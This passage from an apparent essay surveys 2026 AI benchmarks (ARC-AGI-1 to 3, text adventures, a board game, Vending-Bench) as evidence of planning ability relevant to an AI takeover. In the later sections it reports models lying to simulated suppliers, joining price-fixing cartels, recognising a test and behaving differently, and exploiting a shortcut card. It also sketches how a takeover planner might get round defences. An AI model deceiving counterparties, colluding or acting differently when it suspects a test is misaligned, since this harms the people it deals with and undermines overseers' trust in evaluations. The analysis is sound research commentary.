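| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

ARC-AGI-2 briefly strengthened the sceptics' case. o3 scored 3.0%, below the 5% at which Chollet and his colleagues begin to take a score seriously. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, used the result to argue that the leading models were not close to human-level general intelligence and that there was no reason to expect them to reach it within five years. That may still prove right, but the score was out of date within months. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had scored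 31%. The company Poetiq raised that to 54% with a harness (the software around a model during a test) that made the model check and revise its answers. The 2026 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

The competitions set 85% as the score needed to win their grand prize. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 passed that mark, while ARC-AGI-2 lasted 15 months at most. But ARC-AGI-1 gave much less than five years' warning, because language models scored very low for nearly all of that time and then rose from 5% to 87.5% within 2024.

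The best models now score close to the maximum on both tests. Ten models released between June and November 2026 all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 still distinguishes between weaker models. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on it and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%.

### Why the scores rose

ARC Prize's first explanation was reasoning at test time. In its account, a language model stores millions of small procedures learned from text, and an ordinary model fetches one and applies it, but a new puzzle requires a new combination of procedures. ARC Prize supposed that o3 found this combination by writing out many possible lines of reasoning and keeping the most promising, though it said it could only speculate about the details.

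Two facts support this. The o3 preview did better when it used more computing power on each puzzle, which would be odd if it were simply recalling answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports that the newest models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although the public puzzles were probably in their training data too.

Another possible explanation is that o3 had trained on puzzles of the same kind. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody could say how much it helped. But training on the older puzzles cannot have been enough to do well on ARC-AGI-2. *PotARCin*, a 2026 study of the same puzzles, notes reports that o3 had trained on ARC-AGI-1 data, yet the released o3 scored only 3% on the newer puzzles, which use the same format.

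*ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could go much further than training on the published puzzles. They could ask a model to invent new puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this would cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that a hidden test puzzle would resemble one the model had already practised. Chollet had tried to rule out skill gained through such heavy practice, but the scarcity of hand-made puzzles no longer prevents it once a machine can make them. The training would also weaken the comparison with models that do not reason at length, because it would teach reasoning about these puzzles in particular.

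The foundation believes this has happened to both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence is a fragment of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model nonetheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, matching the colours ARC-AGI conventionally assigns to those digits.

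This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material and recognised the format, but it is not evidence that the model had seen the hidden puzzles. The colour code has been public since 2019, and knowing that 3 is green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues concede in their 2025 competition report that they cannot measure how much familiarity with the format helps. The foundation also had a reason to stress the old tests' flaws, because the paper that makes the fuller argument also introduces the new test that replaces them.

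A third explanation is grid size. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas sorted the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by their total number of cells and found that models before o3 were already good at the smallest ones. Those models struggled once the examples contained more than about 512 cells, a limit that o3 raised to perhaps 4,096. Some early failures may therefore have come from losing track of large grids, and some later gains from reading them better.

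These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributes. Memorisation can't account for everything, because one small system solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without earlier training. It started each puzzle with random settings and learned only from that puzzle. Its success also shows that a fair number of the puzzles can be solved without anything like general intelligence.

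### Whether a right answer means the right rule

A solver can produce the correct grid using a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for this by asking models to state their rules for 480 simpler puzzles of the same type. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit every example but failed on the test grid. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy when they read the puzzles as text, but they found the intended ideas considerably less often than people did.

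That study used models from 2025. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer ones on 50 new handmade puzzles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved between 84% and 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, but they scored 31%, 45% and 64% on the new ones. Familiarity with the public puzzles could explain the drop, but the team also judged the new puzzles to be harder than ARC-AGI-1 and ran the models mostly at low reasoning settings. The results therefore don't show how much of the drop came from familiarity. They also predate the models that now lead the table.

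The researchers also checked whether models could use a rule in five other ways: write it as a program, tell valid examples from corrupted ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work back from a second grid to a possible first one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the public puzzles, passing all five checks for 58% of them, though it produced the right grid for 89%. Some drop was to be expected, since a model has five chances to fail instead of one.

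Inconsistency accounts for part of the rest. When a model had written a program that solved the puzzle but got another check wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. Beger and colleagues conclude that models contradict rules they have correctly written down. But each check ran as a separate conversation, so the model could not see its earlier program. The result may instead show that a model finds the right rule in one conversation and misses it in another. Either fault would be serious in a planner, which has to rely on the same rule at every step.

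### Inferring a rule and acting on it

The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a solver can infer a simple world model from what it observes. In the notation s′ = f(s, a), each puzzle shows several examples of a starting state s and the result s′ of applying one fixed rule. The solver must then work out the result for one new starting state. The action a is missing because the solver has nothing to choose.

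Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come closer to simulation. In one, the solver places a series of objects, each in a position that depends on where the previous one went, so the only practical way to find the last position is to work through all the earlier ones. Even there, the solver follows a single process and never compares courses of action to see which would reach a goal.

The puzzle designer also chose the examples to make the rule discoverable. A planner in an unfamiliar place has to choose its own experiments, and may learn nothing from a bad one. Chollet recognised this limit in 2019 and suggested letting solvers request new grids and learn from feedback. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", in contrast to the third, which puts the solver into unfamiliar games without instructions.

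The early low scores were reassuring because a system that could not infer a simple rule from three clear examples was unlikely to work out how an unfamiliar security system responds to intrusion. The leading models' scores no longer offer that reassurance, but they are little evidence of how those models would handle a mistake. A model that misreads a puzzle loses a point and moves on to an unrelated puzzle, whereas one that misreads its situation while carrying out a plan has to continue from the situation its error created.

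## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC Prize's third test puts the player in a small video game with no instructions or worked examples. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. At launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, and 62.7% in one that kept less of the model's thinking from turn to turn.

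### Learning a game by playing it

The benchmark has 135 games, each with several levels that get harder. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical report, the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, press an undo key and click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. People see a picture, and models get the same grid as text. At launch, the prompt told models only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

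The designers left out letters, numbers and anything a player might recognise from ordinary life, such as flowers or keys. To keep the games distinct, they treated two as too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. They also checked that a player pressing keys at random would almost never clear a level, except for some easy opening ones.

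One public game has the code name cd82, chosen to reveal nothing about the game. The screen shows a container and, in the top-left corner, a pattern. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives enough detail to reconstruct how a good player would approach the game.

1. Explore. The player tries the keys and watches what changes. One key turns the container, and another makes it apply paint.
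2. Model the game. The direction of the container decides which side gets the paint, so the player should turn it before painting.
3. Infer the goal. The pattern in the corner is a picture of what the finished painting should look like, although nothing on the screen explains this.
4. Plan. The player works out which turns and dips would reproduce the pattern, carries them out, and revises the plan if the result looks wrong.

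The foundation designed the games to test these four abilities. A Blocksworld problem gives the whole function s′ = f(s, a) and the goal in advance. In ARC-AGI-3 the player starts without knowing either, so some actions are useful only for what the player learns from them. In terms of the cooking example, the games combine new rules with an unstated goal.

Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, and the last 55 are for the ARC Prize Foundation's competition. The hidden games are harder and work differently from the public ones. The foundation's official scores come only from the semi-private set, because anyone can prepare for the public games. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

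### The people behind the 100% mark

To set a human baseline, the foundation recruited members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. The technical report counts 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458. The foundation did not select participants for skill at puzzles, and it paid them a fixed fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person saw a game only once and had at most half an hour for it, though the median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

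As with ARC-AGI-2, a game qualified if at least two testers solved it, this time out of roughly ten. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore again about people as a group. Individuals did much less well. By ARC Prize's count, 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. In the game cd82, eight of the 11 players finished all six levels, while two never got past the second.

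OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the official rules. A model that scores 50% is therefore roughly level with an average tester, at least on the public set. The 100% mark for humans is based on people who succeeded, and is not lowered by those who gave up. momom2, a forum user who read the whole technical report, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. That is too harsh, since models in March also scored far below the average tester.

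### Scoring by the number of actions

A model earns points for finishing levels and loses them for using more actions than people did. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes without penalty. Let h be the number of actions taken by the median person among those who finished a level, and a the number the model took. The score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

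A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. The cap of 115% prevents a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The technical report prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give a maximum of 115%.) To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%.

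A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose a model plays such a game as follows:

| Level | Median person's actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
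| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Stopped at 250 | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4.90, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 32.7%, even though the model cleared four of the five levels and used at most twice the human number of actions on each. A further rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/15 or 66.7%, however few actions the model used. The overall result is the average over all games.

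The scoring rules have changed once since launch. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), on 14 April 2026 the baseline moved from the second-best person on each level to the median person, and the cap rose from 100% to 115%. Under the old baseline, one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach. The foundation put the net effect at about half a percentage point, so the change explains almost none of the later rise in scores.

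### Scores from March to November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models tested at launch, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, although it could rival the best classical planners on disguised planning problems. Either its ability to plan from stated rules did not prepare it to discover rules, or something in the test limited its performance.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
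|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the standard-harness scores for the last three models, which the foundation released on 4 December. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the harness. It is so far above the model's standard-harness score that it presumably came from the provider's harness. The same page lists 99.1% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

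Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses, but many people compared them when Astra came out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW's own launch coverage had also made. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still very steep and leaves little lead time for anyone using the test as a warning.

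Part of the rise may reflect training for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Ning later said that Opus 5 did improve across Witness, but by much less. Anthropic has not explained the gain, so its cause is unknown.

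Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have scored far lower on the official test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 5.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Both had scored around 80% on ARC-AGI-2. Evidently, a model that can infer rules from examples it is given won't necessarily succeed when it has to produce the examples by acting.

But open models did much better in the foundation's 2026 competition, where entrants could build their own harnesses. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed version of an open Qwen model on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed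 rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The table above excludes these entries because they were prepared for the test and played a different set of games. Still, they show that the official scores of 3% and 6% greatly understate what someone could achieve with an open model and enough effort.

### What a model remembers between turns

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. After each action, the model keeps only what it wrote in its reply. The provider's harness, which ARC Prize calls the "Provider Adapter", also preserves the private reasoning behind earlier moves. When the conversation gets too long, this harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

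OpenAI investigated the difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled its researchers. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves and the model's own brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 screens. People needed about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, and by the end of a level that long, the model could no longer see the beginning.

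When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the harness, but the foundation's tests of Astra later showed a larger effect.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the provider's harness at every reasoning setting. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while private reasoning is lost.

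Astra's best run in the provider's harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for 55 games (some $340 per game), compared with $26,000 for its best run in the standard harness. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

The provider's score is the better measure of how well a model could plan in the world. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and anyone running an AI system on a serious task would let it do the same. In the standard harness, a model can fail because it planned badly or because it left something out of its notes, and the score does not show which. The foundation keeps the standard harness because it compares companies on equal terms and because the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The second reason has some merit, since choosing what to write down is part of managing any long task. The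 standard harness also keeps the model's memory in plain words, whereas the provider's harness preserves reasoning that the foundation cannot see. Still, a low score in the standard harness is not reassuring, because the models did not get a fair chance.

Gains from other harnesses are harder to interpret. A team at Duke University built one around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain human knowledge of particular games, which doesn't transfer to new ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not anything made for the test.

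By July, a more general design had done far better on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99%, while Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on the official test, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. This comparison overstates how much the harness (the software around the models) helped, because the public games are easier, the harness's builders could study them, and they used a stronger model to replay the games that had gone badly and kept the better score. Even with a large allowance for these advantages, the models that seemed helpless in the spring could learn most of these games if the harness made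 them keep track of what they had learned.

### How models went wrong, and then right

The foundation records every move and, where it can, the model's reasoning. In the spring it studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize reports that the most common failure was noticing an effect without understanding what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to aim the container and then paint the pattern.

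Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of falling sand, or as the colour-filling game Flood-It. It treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. This is close to what Kambhampati's theory of approximate retrieval predicts.

Another kind of failure followed an early success. In ka59, the player has to get two characters to two targets. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character, a mistake that didn't prevent it from finishing that level. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept to its theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5 had the opposite weakness. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and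 the Tower of Hanoi as explanations, without settling on any.

ARC Prize took these replays as evidence that the models could not fit what they saw into a world model. OpenAI's later findings suggest that lost memory was also a cause. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will have trouble combining a fact from step 4 with one from step 6, or sticking to a theory it formed ten moves ago. Lost memory explains Opus 4.7's false certainty less well. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed to keep its reasoning, it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The spring models probably had both problems, and the replays cannot show how much each contributed.

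Opus 5 was the first model seen to translate the games into algebra. The Decoder reports that it worked out equations for reflection without help. If a mirror line is at position m, an object at position x has its reflection at 2m − x. With the mirror at 10, for example, an object at 7 is reflected at 13. A player who knows this rule can predict where the reflection will go for every possible move without trying any. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

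ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra went further, inventing a compact shorthand for each game and carrying it forward in its notes. In s5i5, a game of rods that grow and shrink, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed three changes, in order, to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Other entries recorded which spot on the screen worked each control. In a different game, Astra kept a turn counter alongside its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. These notes resemble the states and actions of a formal planning problem, except that Astra had to discover them. The notes alone don't establish that Astra has an internal world model, because a model's notes need not reflect how it computes its moves.

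The foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find a path through the maze, then added one for fights and another that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened. This is counterfactual simulation, although ordinary code did the simulating. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation treats these runs as results for the model and its software together.

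Even without programming tools, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the provider's harness, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

The comparison somewhat favors the model, which can think at great length before each move without using any actions, while a person with half an hour per game will often find it quicker to press a key and see what happens. The human testers also earned their bonus for finishing, however many actions they used. Astra's advantage therefore may not mean that it learns faster than people in general. But Astra can't have won by trying everything, because that would have taken a great many actions.

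### How far the games resemble a takeover

OpenAI's launch statement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-3 among the tests that the model saturates. ARC Prize agrees that Astra met its standard, which was to build a causal model of a new environment and reach a goal without specific instructions, but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result) and that their rules and goals are fixed and limited. Marcus expects many problems to appear in open-ended real-world tasks and suspects that the model does best where it can verify an answer. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth test in early 2027 to measure whether models can invent ideas.

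ARC-AGI-3 tests planning without precedent better than it tests the other four demands that a sudden takeover would make on a planner. A player has no worked solution to copy, and the hidden games differ from the public ones. But people designed each game so that others could solve it in minutes using everyday ideas about objects and movement, and every level has a solution. Someone attempting an unprecedented plan in the real world has no assurance that a solution exists or that everyday ideas would be enough to find it.

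The games contain hidden information, since the player starts without knowing the rules or the goal, but the player can easily uncover it by experimenting. Pressing a key in cd82 shows what the key does, and a rule learned this way stays true for the rest of the game. By contrast, a system probing a company's network might set off an alarm, and an official who believed one lie may not believe the next. The guards in tu93 are the closest thing to opponents in the replays, but they follow fixed rules that Astra could write down as a program. They do not try to work out what the player is planning or change their behaviour in response.

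The ban on practice is only partly realistic. Models play each hidden game for the first time, a much stricter condition than for a chess program, which trains on the game it plays. Within a game, though, models can learn the basics on an easy first level, some games have an undo key, and a mistake usually loses no more than a few points. The games are also short, with a median time of 8.1 minutes for people who finished one, so a near-perfect score is little evidence that a model could sustain a plan for weeks.

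## Games with opponents and simulated businesses

Unlike the puzzles, some tests involve hidden information, chance, other parties with their own aims, and hundreds or thousands of linked decisions. The most informative results of 2026 come from an obscure board game, a simulated vending-machine business and small companies with real customers. Models improved a great deal in the board game and the simulated business, but they still lost money with real customers.

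### Famous games and their guides

NetHack, a computer game from 1987, looks like a good test of planning under uncertainty. The player explores a new dungeon in every game, and a single mistake with a monster or an unidentified object can end the game. *BALROG* (2024) included NetHack as one of six games for testing language models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the NetHack score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the dungeon level (up to 50) and experience level (up to 30) that the model reaches.

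NetHack is a poor test of planning in new situations because players have been writing guides to it for decades, and language models have almost certainly trained on them. The layout changes from game to game, but the guides cover the monsters, objects and dangers, so a model that survives may just be following their advice.

Failure in a famous game can be more revealing than success. GPT-4o knew that rotten food was dangerous in NetHack, yet it died from eating it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about current models, but newer models have also failed to act on what they knew in other games.

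Having a guide to a game in the training data also helps less than one might expect. *TextQuests* (2025) tested models on 25 classic Infocom text adventures, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. Grok 4 got through 31.2% of a game on average without clues and 61.4% with them, and o3 went from 30.9% to 60.4%. The clues should have added little if the models had remembered published solutions well. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* describes models that misremembered what they had done, went round in loops and repeated old actions.

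One remedy for contamination is to write a new game, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3. A blogger did the same with a ten-room text adventure in which the player has to collect three keys. The hardest puzzle is to find a crank's handle and use it to rotate a room. derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that no model solved the game from April 2026 until Opus 5, which came out in July. The result is only suggestive, because this is a single small game and its author had been blogging about it since April.

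The other remedy is to change a rule in an existing game so that remembered advice no longer applies. Epoch AI has tried this with a board game.

### An obscure board game, played ten times over

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests models on a card game in which the player explores a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because few people know it, it requires little spatial reasoning, and it mixes long-term strategy with turn-by-turn tactics. Each playthrough covers the first five days of the story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is the number of objectives met, out of 21, and the model has to discover what the objectives are. The model gets the rulebook and ten playthroughs, and it can keep notes between them. The first eight are for practice, and the better score from the last two counts.

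The main danger is fatigue. The player starts by building a deck of 24 cards, and each point of fatigue removes one. The day ends when the deck runs out, so the cards serve as health, time and resources. If the player draws one card per round and loses f more to fatigue, a day lasts about 24 / (1 + f) rounds. An expert keeps f near 0.6 and gets about 15 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round to fatigue and lasts just over five rounds.

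Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round, leaving them fewer than eight rounds a day. They pursued objectives while creatures they could have neutralised wore them down. They also explored too little. The game offers 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest, but every model used one favourite type in at least half of its practice games. Over 30 playthroughs, scores stayed flat and far below an expert's 20 objectives.

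The researchers then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, but the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives with it. As with GPT-4o and the rotten food, they played badly despite having good advice. A later, more explicit guide helped more, so the poor results may have been partly due to the first guide.

Within three months, GPT-6 Astra's average score had passed that of the median person in a group of 13 whom Epoch AI had tested over the summer, and leading models now occasionally match the best human player. Part of Astra's jump in score came from a single card that let it skip much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had played the card without making full use of it. The best human player had also found this use for it.

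Epoch AI then banned the card and deleted it from all the reference material. Several other leading models had never exploited the card, so they scored about the same without it. Epoch AI gives no figure for how much Astra's score fell, so the rule change doesn't show how much its strength depended on exploiting the card. The change also didn't test for memorised strategies in the usual way, because few people have written about this version of the game.

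The ban makes sense for measuring general learning, but a test that removes shortcuts will understate how dangerous a planner could be. An AI attempting a takeover would not need to overcome every defence if it could find one way around them. Astra found a shortcut of this kind in a game that it is unlikely to have memorised.

Models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a full run of ten playthroughs with a run of two. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit in July found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy, but by October the notes had improved too.

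The run of two playthroughs is the better guide to takeover risk, because a real attempt allows no practice. A model that completed five of its objectives only because it had practiced would do much worse on its first attempt. The game also has no thinking opponent, since its creatures follow rules printed on cards.

### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench 2*, built by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, is a simulation in which suppliers and customers can work against the model. The model starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to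 a deal, and good ones can go bankrupt. Customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

In the first version of the test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model failed in some runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point when the model's memory filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the cause.

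The best models of 2026 no longer fail in this way, and scores have risen accordingly. Andon Labs finds that they work at a steady rate all year and earn more mainly by finding or negotiating better prices.

| Reported (2026) | Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
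| September | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

These are averages of five or six runs, and results vary a lot from run to run. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than Andon Labs' margin of error for Astra alone.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the record. Andon Labs calculated that figure by assuming earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, rather than by having people play. It also fitted a straight line to the record scores of Western models, and the line rises by $822 a month. At that pace, models would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. This is a weak forecast, especially as the record rose by over $4,000 between July and September. Still, a score that climbs steadily from a low base gives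 more warning than a sudden jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

A newer model does not always earn more. Opus 4.8 made less than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic listed weak resistance to adversarial agents among the reasons. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays an account by Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the published paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of a set-up. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale discounts, paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods, and finished twelfth.

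So contamination may have lowered this score instead of raising it, though Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model avoiding risks. If a model classifies its suppliers as fake, its behavior toward them is also not reliable evidence of how it would treat real ones.

### Bluffing suppliers and fixing prices

Bargaining is the part of Vending-Bench most like facing opponents in a takeover, because a good negotiator has to predict how the supplier will respond to an offer. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows models using lies to bargain. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

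In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested from the first supplier but not received. The second supplier matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied its real purchase prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than all three and never did, so scoring well on the test does not require deception.

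This is fairly good evidence that a model can choose a false statement for its effect on someone else, but poor evidence of novel planning, because inventing a rival offer is an old bargaining tactic. The simulated supplier was also easy to fool. A real wholesaler might ask for an invoice, phone the competitor or already know the usual price of soda.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 suggested or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

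In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, with an average balance of $10,530, 27% less than it made on its own. Opus 5.5 made 12% less in competition and Grok 4.7 made 25% less. The models were bound to make less because the machines shared customers, so these figures do not show that the models plan worse against opponents.

Unlike Blocksworld and ARC-AGI-3, the arena gives models rivals that react. But those rivals are other language models, with similar training and perhaps similar habits. A plan that works because another model predictably agrees to join a cartel might fail against a human shopkeeper who refuses or reports it to the authorities.

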